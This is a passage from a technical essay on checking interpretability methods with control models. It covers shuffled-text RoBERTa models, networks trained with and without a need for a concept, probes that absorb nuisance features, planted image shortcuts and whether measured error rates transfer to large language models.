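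Some results don't fit the division between tests with and without fitted parameters. On a third set of sentences, tested without fitted parameters, the ordinary model scored 68.7% and the single-word model 68.1%. A fitted probe for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped did separate the models, with scores of 81.8% and 58.4%. A probe for the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree wrongly ranked the single-word model higher, at 40.2% against 36.0% for the ordinary model. What a task requires seems to matter as much as whether the test fits parameters.

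### Word order that survived the shuffle

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models and found that the shuffled ones still carried information about word order. This challenges the assumption that they lacked the concept. A linear probe received the activations for two words from an ordinary sentence and predicted which came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time on the ordinary model and 71.8% on the single-word model. Another probe predicted a word's position with an R² of 0.68 on the ordinary model and 0.60 on the shuffled one.

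RoBERTa gets its information about order from position embeddings, vectors that it learns for each position in the text and adds to the word vectors. Both probes did little better than guessing on a model that Sinha and colleagues trained on normal text without these embeddings. The shuffled model had evidently learned useful position embeddings, although its training sentences were supposed to contain no useful order. Ravishankar and colleagues identified three sources for this.

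The first is the way language models split rare words into pieces (subword tokens). *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-2 splitting "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. A model could therefore predict a hidden piece better by using the positions next to it, and could use neighbouring words in the same way when it later received normal sentences.

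Some neighbouring words also stay together by chance. A sentence of *N* words has *N* − 1 neighbouring pairs, and a random shuffle preserves each with a probability of 1/*N*, so on average slightly less than one pair survives per sentence, whatever the sentence's length. That is a fifth of the pairs in a five-word sentence and one in 25 in a 25-word sentence.

The last source is a link between word frequency and sentence length. For example, "Thank" is common in short sentences such as "Thank you". Only long sentences have a 40th position, so words typical of long sentences are more common there, even after a perfect shuffle. A model can use this to distinguish late positions from early ones.

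To test these explanations, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller models on 100,000 sentences and measured how the embeddings of different positions correlated. When they shuffled each sentence before splitting it into tokens, the correlations clearly depended on the distance between positions. Shuffling after the split weakened this pattern, and drawing tokens at random from the whole corpus while keeping the original sentence lengths removed it. They then divided the vocabulary in half and drew 80% of the tokens in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other. The pattern returned, even though the order within each sentence was random.

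These experiments show that shuffled text can retain information about word order, but not how much that information raised the scores on syntax. The small models were too limited for realistic tasks, and the researchers evaluated them by their position embeddings rather than with a syntactic probe.

### True detections among the false positives

If a negative control has the concept, the experimenter will count a correct detection as a false positive. This distorts the measured rate, as happens when positive controls never learned their variable. For example, if 30% of the supposed negative controls have the concept, a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 will have an apparent false-positive rate of 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, about six times the true rate.

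Surviving word order probably explains some of the shuffled models' scores. Ravishankar and colleagues found that a syntactic probe's accuracy on the single-word model came closest to its accuracy on the ordinary model for links between adjacent words, where surviving order would help most. The models trained on shuffled runs kept even more real syntax, so their high probe scores are weak evidence against the probe. The single-word model also seems to have learned some grammar, since it chose the right form in 70.7% of the constructed sentence pairs, although it could have learned to do this from which words occur together.

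Contamination is a much less convincing explanation for the models trained on randomly drawn words. Their training text had almost no English syntax, apart from names that Sinha and colleagues kept whole, and they scored 50.1% on the constructed pairs. Yet the nonlinear probe linked 74.2% of words correctly. These models may have learned to track neighbouring positions from words that were split into pieces. The probe could then have learned which words and positions tend to be linked from its own 12,543 parsed training sentences. If so, its score shows that syntax can be decoded from the activations, but not that pre-training put it there.

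*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no syntax in the single-word model. The researchers used a structural probe, which maps words to points so that the distances between them match the distances in a grammatical tree. The probe recovered 81.5% of the tree's links from BERT but at best 9.3% from the shuffled RoBERTa. In BERT, a link's chance of recovery also fell steadily with the logarithm of the distance between its two words in the sentence (median R² = 0.777), but this pattern was almost absent in the shuffled model (0.102). The researchers take this as evidence that their findings are not artefacts of the scoring method or the test sentences.

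The result of 9.3% is suspiciously low. A random tree on *N* words contains any given link with probability 2/*N*, which is 8% to 10% for sentences of 20 to 25 words, so the probe did about as well as chance. But Ravishankar and colleagues could read word positions from the same model, and a probe with access to positions should at least find many links between neighbouring words. Sinha and colleagues' linear probe scored 57.2% on this model with text from the same newspaper collection. The structural probe may be worse at using word positions, or something may have gone wrong in processing this model. Vigneaux and colleagues compared the model with BERT instead of the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on normal text. Running that matched model through the same code would help to show which explanation is right.

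### Listing the paths

Before using a shuffled model as a negative control, an experimenter should list every path by which the concept could survive the shuffle, and then close or measure each one. For syntax, the list includes at least these:

| What survives | How to close or measure the path |
|---|---|
| Pieces of a word stay in order | Shuffle the tokens instead of the words |
| Some neighbours stay together by chance | Count them, or reshuffle until none remain |
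| Sentences of the same length get the same new order | Use a new random seed for every sentence |
| Word choice depends on sentence length | Draw the words for all sentences from one distribution |
| Words from the same sentence stay together | Draw words from the whole corpus |
| The probe learns syntax from its own training data | Run the probe on random networks, or use a test without fitted parameters |

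Sinha and colleagues originally shuffled every sentence with the same random seed, so sentences of the same length were rearranged in the same way, and a model might have learned to undo the rearrangement. When they trained another model on text shuffled with varied seeds, its scores after fine-tuning were similar on most tasks (for example, 92.0% on paraphrases, compared with 89.7% for the original model). They concluded that the models had not reconstructed the original order, but they did not report syntactic probe results for the new model.

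Experiments by Kallini and colleagues show that this path is worth checking. They trained GPT-2 models on sentences whose tokens were shuffled, either into a new random order for each sentence or into an order fixed by the sentence's length. The models predicted the text better when the order was fixed. A fixed shuffle can also be reversed, so the original syntax is hidden but still recoverable.

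The experimenter can train a separate control to block each way the shuffled text could still convey the concept, then run the concept test on all of them. If the score drops when tokens are shuffled instead of words, the difference estimates how much keeping each word's tokens together contributed. If the score stays high when every route through the training text is blocked, the likely cause is the probe or the test sentences. A low score needs checking too, because a model trained only on shuffled text may process normal sentences unusually, which could make the test look more specific than it is.

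### Choosing what to shuffle

Removing more of the ways a model could learn the concept makes it a cleaner control but less like the target model. On the paraphrase task, the models trained on randomly drawn words scored 58.6% after fine-tuning, barely above the 56.6% of a model that started from random weights. Shuffled text was attractive as a control because models trained on it matched the ordinary model in general knowledge of language, and the models trained on randomly drawn words no longer did.

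One solution is to scramble only the part of the text that carries the concept. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for properties of numbers, such as whether they are even or which digit they end in. It trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. One control replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, and left the other words unchanged. Another swapped the sequence of numbers in one text with the sequence from another text, which kept the numbers' relation to each other but broke their relation to the words.

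The researchers compared two tests on the vectors the models learned for the numbers 0 to 999. A Fourier test, which looks for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, found them in the model trained on ordinary text and in every model trained on scrambled text. The other test used a linear probe to predict the remainder after dividing a number by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 96 for telling odd from even numbers and 85 for the last digit on a transformer trained on ordinary text. Its score dropped substantially when they swapped the numbers between texts, and fell to chance when they drew each number at random.

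The Fourier patterns survived because the random draws preserved how often each number occurs, and those frequencies have the same repeating pattern before any training. The Fourier test would therefore have given a false positive on the random-draw model if used to check whether the model had learned to separate numbers by their remainders. The probe correctly gave a negative result. Fu and colleagues also proved that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed, because differences between numbers with the same remainder can obscure the pattern.

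At the other extreme, an experimenter can replace the text altogether. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) tested a score of how closely a model's activations correspond to human brain activity. Three models trained to fill in hidden parts of non-linguistic data, such as protein sequences, scored at most 0.03, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. This is good evidence that the correspondence depends on training on language. It can't show whether syntax, word meanings or word frequencies are responsible, because protein sequences contain none of them.

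Compute also limits which variants can be used, since each needs its own training runs. Sinha and colleagues' models each took up to 72 hours to train on 64 GPUs. They trained three seeds per variant, and a test with only three null models can't give a p-value below 0.25. Reaching 0.05 requires 19 null models, which could take about 88,000 GPU-hours to train.

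## Paired models trained with and without a need for the concept

Shuffling a model's training text removes grammar, but also everything else the model could have learned from word order. To isolate the concept more precisely, an experimenter can train a matched pair of networks with the same architecture, task and number of examples, changing only whether knowing the concept helps with the task. A good test for whether a network uses the concept should return "yes" for the network trained where the concept helps and "no" for the other.

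### Inference in a single tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built such pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training examples, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. One network trained on this set, where tense never varies and so can't help it choose an answer. The other trained on the same number of examples from the full collection, where tense does vary. The researchers made similar pairs by keeping only examples with singular subjects or only examples with singular objects.

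They used four architectures. One adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, and the others are versions of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions. After training, they froze each network and fitted a small neural probe that predicted the property from the network's sentence vectors. No word that determines the property, such as a verb for tense, appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising these words.

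The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. The last row is the pair with the largest gap in the original experiment.

| Property and network | Ordinary | Filtered | Ordinary, random word vectors | Filtered, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, BiLSTM (average) | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number, BiLSTM (average) | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
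| Object number, BiLSTM (average) | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Subject number, BiLSTM (last state) | 81.5 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 |

The probe was about as accurate on networks that did not need the property as on the ordinary ones. Its accuracy was higher on the ordinary network in ten of the 12 pairs, but the average difference across all 12 was only 0.8 points. Accuracy was above 70% on all 24 networks, so a test with a 70% threshold would have had a sensitivity of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1, and a positive result would have been no evidence that a network used the property.

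Much of the probe's accuracy came from the word vectors. Both networks in a pair started from vectors pretrained on a large body of text, which already carried information about tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the full collection from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the averaging BiLSTM and from 83.7% to 60.1% for the network that adds up word vectors. Someone who had probed only the ordinary network might have concluded that the inference task taught it tense. The last two columns show that the paired networks still scored about the same as each other when both started from random vectors.

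### A letter that means nothing

The rules that sorted real sentences by tense agreed with the labels of an existing probing benchmark only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the filtered set. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also created an artificial task in which they controlled every letter. A network receives two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and has to predict whether they begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings, and later probed for whether a string contained a *c*.

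| Version of the task | Strings that contain a *c* | Probe accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | A random half | 90.3 |
| Unrelated to the answer | First strings that begin with *a* | 93.6 |
| Partial clue | All strings that begin with *a* | 91.1 |
| Complete clue | Both strings, whenever the answer is "same" | 100.0 |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.2%. The network solved its task perfectly in all four versions. The first version didn't require tracking the *c*, but the probe still detected it nine times out of ten. Smaller networks gave lower probe scores, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information their task doesn't require. Larger probes did not necessarily score higher.

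The *c* is part of the input, so the network's final state may retain some trace of it even without training. Running the same probe on an untrained BiLSTM would measure how much. The complete-clue version is also a doubtful positive control for whether a network uses the *c*, because a network could solve the task from either the *c* or the first letters, and a perfect score doesn't show which it used.

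### Encoded but unused

The probe gave positive results on networks that had no use for the property, which can be read as a fault in the probe. But the property may have been present in those networks, in which case the mistake is to conclude that they use it. The choice between these readings depends on the claim the test was meant to support.

| Claim | The filtered network is | A "yes" on it is |
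|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode tense from the activations | a positive control | correct |
| A need for tense in training made it decodable | a negative control | wrong |
| The network uses tense to make inferences | probably a negative control | probably wrong |

Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes can reveal what a representation contains, however it came to be there. They object only to treating that as evidence about what the network relies on.

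The last row includes the word "probably" because filtering removes the reward for using tense but doesn't penalise a network that responds to it. A network trained almost entirely on past-tense sentences might behave differently on present-tense ones. To check, the experimenter could change the tense of both sentences in cases where the right answer stays the same, and count how often the network's answer changes.

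The ordinary network also may not be a positive control for use. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which linguistic skills a real dataset requires. If few of the inferences depend on tense, neither network needed it, and even a perfect test for use would give the same result for both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe can give false positives about use, but it doesn't show much about how well any test would detect real use.

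A model can also use a property on some inputs but not on others. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these cases, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The same model could therefore serve as a positive control for use on the inputs it gets right and as a negative control on those it gets wrong.

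*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on synthetic data with known features. Training made the features a task required easier to decode than in an untrained network. It suppressed the features the task didn't need, along with some of those it did. An experimenter who wants a negative control for decodability therefore can't assume that training has either preserved or removed a feature the task doesn't need.

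Ravichander and colleagues tried to remove information about the *c* from the network by training it to solve the string task while preventing a second classifier from detecting the *c*. In the pure-noise version, that classifier did no better than guessing, but a new one, trained afterwards, detected the *c* with 94.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the original network. In the version where the *c* was unrelated to the answer, one setting lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 62.3%, but others left it above 99%. A property can therefore remain detectable even when the classifier used in training fails to detect it.

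### A probe that borrows other features

The probes discussed so far detected properties that were in the activations. A probe can also learn a mixture of the concept and something correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for a perfect score, so that the extra information cannot improve accuracy.

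Their lemma concerns linear probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest example. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on examples that a linear probe can separate perfectly. Suppose one part of the activations depends on the concept and another depends on the network's main task. If the task part also correctly separates the few examples closest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe, the probe with the largest margin will give the task part some weight.

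In two dimensions, let *p* be the concept feature and *m* the task feature, and take four examples:

| Concept | *p* | *m* | Distance using *p* only | Distance using *p* + *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Present | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Absent | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Absent | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The signs of *p* and *p* + *m* both classify every example correctly. The margin is 1 for *p* and 1.41 for *p* + *m*, where every example is either (1 + 1)/√2 or (3 − 1)/√2 from the boundary. No other straight boundary has a larger margin, so training produces the probe that weights the two features equally.

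The task feature agrees with the concept in only two of the four examples, so it is useless as a predictor on its own. It still affects the probe because the two examples where it agrees are the hardest to classify. Balancing the training data as a whole therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore the task feature. On a new example with *p* = 1 and *m* = −2, this probe would classify the concept as absent, although *p* alone would give the correct answer.

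### Detecting a concept that is not there

The mixture matters more when the network lacks the concept. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a sentence contains number words such as "fifteen". The concept was sentence length, which they controlled by adding the word "pad" ten times. They used training data in which length did not help with the task, so that the network would learn to represent number words but not length.

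They then probed for length, using sets of sentences in which the two labels were correlated to different degrees. κ is the share of sentences in which the labels agree, as when sentences with number words are long and the others are short. At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe was right about half the time and so correctly gave no evidence of the concept. The probe's accuracy rose with κ, although the network was the same.

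A probe that detects only number words, and guesses "long" whenever it finds them, is right in a share κ of cases. At κ = 0.9 it would score 90%, so a test with a threshold of 80% would return a false positive on every network that had learned the task. When the representation did contain the concept, a probe was right about 94.5% of the time at κ = 0.5, and correlation raised that figure too. High accuracy on correlated data therefore doesn't show whether a network has the concept.

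Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to detect contradictions. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "never", and the model's training examples contained none. At κ = 0.5 the probe did no better than guessing, whereas Ravichander and colleagues could decode properties well even when their models didn't need them. The two studies used different networks, properties and probes. In the related deletion experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained each linear probe for only one pass through a few thousand examples, which may be too little to detect a weak trace of a concept. Their negative result is therefore weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy with κ.

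### When deletion gives a false alarm

To test whether a network uses a property, amnesic probing repeatedly deletes the property, as Jiang did, and checks whether the network performs worse. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that the method's inventors found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. But the deletion also depends on a probe, so it has the same faults.

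Suppose the main task in the four examples above uses only the sign of *m*. Deleting the probe's direction, *p* + *m*, moves the first and third examples to (0, 0) and the others to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). For half of the examples, *m* is then zero, so the task classifier has no sign to use. An experimenter would see the accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the concept.

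Kumar and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained not to use the concept. In the number-word task, repeated deletion eventually reduced accuracy to chance at every value of κ, and did so faster at higher values. In the contradiction task, it reduced accuracy to chance at every value except κ = 0.5. Amnesic probing would have given a false positive in these cases. Jiang's comparison with random directions would probably not prevent the error, because random directions are much less likely to carry the task's own features.

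Stopping early didn't solve the problem. With κ = 0.8 in the number-word task, accuracy first dropped at the seventh deletion. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any deletion. The procedure had mixed the features and made the classifier sensitive to a concept it had not previously used.

Kumar and colleagues propose checking that any such method, when applied to a classifier that doesn't use the concept, does not produce a classifier that does. Matched training provides the classifiers for this check. The contradiction task suggests that it also helps to use probe data in which the concept and task labels are unrelated, but the worked example shows that this is not a guarantee.

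### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, examined the same problem in larger language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Suppose the concept *T* and a nuisance *N*, another attribute that may occur with it, are each 0 or 1. The scores *T* and *T* + 0.5*N* both rank every example with the concept above every example without it, so both are perfect by the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve. But only *T* + 0.5*N* changes when *N* changes and *T* doesn't.

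To measure how much this happens in practice, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes per setting, varying the layer, the fitting method and the strength of regularisation. In the main condition, the nuisance agreed with the concept in 90% of training examples. Klein then edited texts so that only the nuisance changed, for example by switching a surgeon's name and pronouns from male to female in a biography. Nuisance sensitivity is the average shift in the probe's score after these edits, divided by the score gap between texts with and without the concept. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means the edit moved the score as far as changing the concept would.

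The table includes only probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one in their setting.

| Concept / nuisance | Best area under curve | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service / opinion of food | 0.97–0.98 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review / first person | 0.99 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
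| Negative review / negation | 0.99 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Two equally accurate probes for occupation could therefore differ more than fourfold in their sensitivity to gender. Choosing the more accurate probe would not reliably help, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

The results for negation and the first person, the two nuisances in the review data, suggest that the problem comes more from the probe's training data than from natural associations. In ordinary reviews, negative opinions often contain negation but are no more likely than positive ones to be in the first person. Yet when the training samples made both nuisances agree with the concept equally often, probes absorbed the first person at least as much as negation. With uncorrelated training data, the net shift mostly disappeared for gender, negation and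 the first person. It remained larger in some probes for restaurant service, where the model's activation directions for service and food were similar.

Klein's best remedy, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts, is to rank candidate probes by their accuracy on examples where the concept and the nuisance disagree. For occupation in Qwen, this lowered the average sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13, and adding probes with the nuisance directions removed to the candidates lowered it to 0.03. The area under the curve fell by only 0.001 to 0.002.

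Language models wrote most of the edits and filtered them, so some edits may have changed more than the nuisance. People wrote the edits to opinions of food, and only 41% of those passed the filter. The probes' sensitivity to nuisances that Klein did not test is also unknown. The edits show what in the text affects a probe's score, but not whether the model uses the concept. Their practical advantage over matched pairs is that they don't require retraining the language model.

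### Image classifiers with planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a measured level of use of the concept that an image classifier had to reach before it counted as a positive control, which none of the studies above did. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, detect arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as pre-puberty hands.

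They then measured whether each classifier relied on the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then counted how many the classifier now assigned to the class paired with the shortcut. They labeled a classifier "spurious" if more than 85% of the images switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. This check is independent of the methods under test and excludes the uncertain cases in between.

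Some methods produce heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps using a similarity score, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The detection measure compares a spurious classifier's map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for a normal classifier given the same tagged image. The cause-for-concern measure compares the two classifiers' maps on ordinary images, which are all a tester would have if nobody knew about the shortcut. If those maps are very similar, the tester has little chance of noticing anything wrong.

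| Heat-map method (bone age, hospital tag) | Detection | False alarm | Similarity on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but often also when the classifier didn't. For dog breeds, the gradient method's maps matched the ideal better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A tester who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which classifier it was. All the heat-map methods did poorly at revealing reliance on background blur.

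TCAV, the concept-based method from the melanoma study, gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for each spurious signal by name, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. TCAV can test only for concepts that researchers supply, and when they supplied only ordinary medical concepts, its results did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal classifiers.

### When the tester does not know what to look for

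Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using these explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some learned in advance about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
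|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants weren't warned about possible shortcuts, no method led them to reject the spurious classifiers. Two methods lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so the explanations may have raised some doubts. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those with TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. A tool can therefore have a much higher detection rate in a study where everyone knows the planted signal than in an audit, where the signal is unknown.

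Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a simple test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detection, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps, so a high score need not mean that a map is informative. The low similarities in the last column of the heat-map table, 0.35 to 0.39, are also hard to interpret without a comparison between two normal classifiers started from different seeds, because their maps might be just as dissimilar.

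Cardozo and colleagues dealt with this variation by training 100 spurious and 100 clean classifiers for each shortcut, all with different starting weights, on simple computer-generated shapes. They used explanations from 70 of each kind to train a second network to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the other 30. On one dataset, it identified the kind of classifier from a heat map with 98.7% to 100% accuracy, depending on the shortcut. It was almost as accurate on images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to unaffected classes, where the researchers saw no obvious sign of it. On the other dataset, its accuracy with heat maps was 72% to 83%. With a concept-based method, its accuracy was 57% to 74% across both datasets.

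Participants in the earlier study did not know the shortcut, but the second network had learned from 70 classifiers with the same shortcut it later had to detect. Its success shows that the heat maps contain a trace of that shortcut, not that anyone could find a new one without first training matched controls for it. Testing the network on classifiers with a different shortcut would more closely resemble an audit. With only 30 clean classifiers, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 9.5% even if none of them had raised a false alarm.

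## Whether error rates measured on small models hold for large ones

Most of the error rates in the preceding sections come from networks that an experimenter can train by the dozen. The model people most want to test is usually a large language model. Its developer trained it once, at great expense, and nobody is going to train twenty more with the concept and twenty without it. Someone who finds that a probe detects 18 of 20 planted variables in small transformers, and then applies it to a frontier model, is assuming that the detection rate is the same in both.

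### The transfer assumption

Let *C* be 1 if a model has the concept and 0 if it lacks it, let *S* be the test's score, and let *t* be the threshold for a "yes". The inference requires that

P(*S* ≥ *t* | *C*, control models) = P(*S* ≥ *t* | *C*, models like the target)

for both values of *C*. When *C* is 1, this means equal sensitivity, and when *C* is 0, it means an equal false-positive rate.

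The score also depends on other things, such as how often the concept occurs in the training data, how strongly the network represents it, whether it does so along a fixed direction, and which other features overlap with it. If *z* stands for one combination of these properties, then

P(*S* ≥ *t* | *C*, population) = Σ P(*S* ≥ *t* | *C*, *z*) × P(*z* | *C*, population),

where the sum runs over all combinations. Even if the test works equally well on a given combination in small and large models, its overall error rates will differ if the combinations are not equally common in both. An experimenter who knew how common each one was in large models could correct for this by reweighting the results, but nobody knows that. Reweighting also fails if large models have some further property that affects the score and that the experimenter left out of *z*.

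Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a question of transportability, which in causal inference means whether a conclusion from one setting holds in another. They want interpretability researchers to state the conditions under which a finding should transfer. They also cite circuits that explained a model's behaviour on one set of prompts but proved brittle on another. If a finding can fail to transfer between prompts in the same model, there is little reason to assume it will transfer between models.

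### Where the assumption is likely to fail

Planted concepts tend to be more clearly defined, more frequent and more linear than natural ones. Every legal move in Othello depends on the state of the board, whereas sarcasm matters in a small share of texts and has no sharp boundary. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a direction by construction, while a language model may store some concepts in other ways. These differences make planted concepts easier to detect, so sensitivity measured on them is probably higher than it would be for natural concepts.

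A false-positive rate measured on a small model is probably too low for a large one, because a small network trained on a simple world contains few other variables that a probe could detect instead of the concept. A language model contains many, and ordinary text seldom changes one without changing others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method that learns concepts from pairs of differing texts, which can't separate sentiment from topic if every change in sentiment comes with a change in topic. Klein's probes for occupation partly measured gender, an error that could not have appeared in a network that had never learned about gender.

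The right baseline for a large model is also unclear, because chance scores can differ widely even between models of similar size. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* measured how much of a given direction lies within a small subspace, such as the one spanned by three directions for moral content, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For comparison, it scored random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. The 95th percentile of these random scores was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.36 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen, although all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. A score of 0.5 would therefore be unusual for a random direction in OLMo-3 and Llama but not in Qwen. In Qwen, a single dimension carries 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions point the same way.

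One remedy is to rescale all dimensions to the same variance, and another is to remove the dominant ones. They gave opposite results on whether the direction for refusing a request lies in the moral subspace. After rescaling, refusal scored 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. After removal, it scored 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The paper concludes that no choice of null can make such a measurement reliable, and that the experimenter should change the prompt format or measure at another position. Since two reasonable nulls led to opposite conclusions about the same 7-billion-parameter model, a null taken from small transformers is a poor guide to a frontier model.

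Freezing the test, as a control study requires, doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing in another model. The same paper added up the contributions of a network's components to a direction and compared the sum with the true total. The ratio was about 1 in Llama and Qwen, but 3.05 in OLMo-3, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the rest. OLMo-3 still passed the original check, which required only a ratio of at least 0.90. Comparing models at the same layer number can also mislead. At layer 16, where Llama's answer was already settled, Llama and OLMo-3 differed by 1.03 on a measure of whether adding harmful content to a request affects refusal more than removing it does. At layer 12, before either model's answer was settled, the difference was only 0.26.

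Some of these differences can make a test look worse than it is. A large model may represent a concept more clearly than a small one that has barely learned it, and in that case the control study underestimates the test's sensitivity on the large model.

### Clear cases and hard cases

Medical researchers use the term spectrum bias for a related problem, in which accuracy measured on clear cases overstates accuracy on hard ones. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced tumours but only 40% of early ones. Researchers evaluate it on patients with advanced cancer and on healthy volunteers, 2% of whom test positive. A family doctor then uses it on people with symptoms. Three quarters of those who have cancer are at an early stage, so the sensitivity is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.54. Half of those without cancer have a harmless condition that raises the same marker, and 20% of them test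 positive. The false-positive rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11.

| | Research study | Doctor's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 47.5 | 4.9 |
| Probability of cancer after a positive result, if 10% have it | 0.84 | 0.35 |

Both columns use the same blood test. For a concept test, the healthy volunteers correspond to networks with random weights, and the people with the harmless condition correspond to trained networks that have learned something correlated with the concept.

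*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows a similar gap within one network, Boltz-1, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. The researchers gave a language model five short stretches of protein, four of which activated the same dictionary entry of a sparse autoencoder, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 97% of the time on 20 entries that respond to a particular amino acid, but 48% of the time on the six entries that best matched structural or functional concepts. Only three of those six reached the 50% that the study required before calling an entry interpretable.

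Even those three passes are weak evidence that the judge can recognise structure or function, because the three entries also respond mostly to one amino acid. In the main experiment, a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than the judge (36.3% against 34.3%). In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other four, the judge was right only 15.3% of the time. The 97% correctly measured how well the judge recognises amino acids, but it is almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises harder concepts.

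Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether entries reappear in autoencoders trained from other random seeds, which some researchers take as a sign that an entry is worth studying. The best entries for single amino acids reappeared 56% of the time, compared with 15% for those for functional annotations, such as the places where a protein binds zinc. Some of this gap may arise because the functional entries matched their concepts less well. Still, someone who validated this test on amino acids alone would expect it to keep far more functional entries than it does.

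### What graded controls can settle

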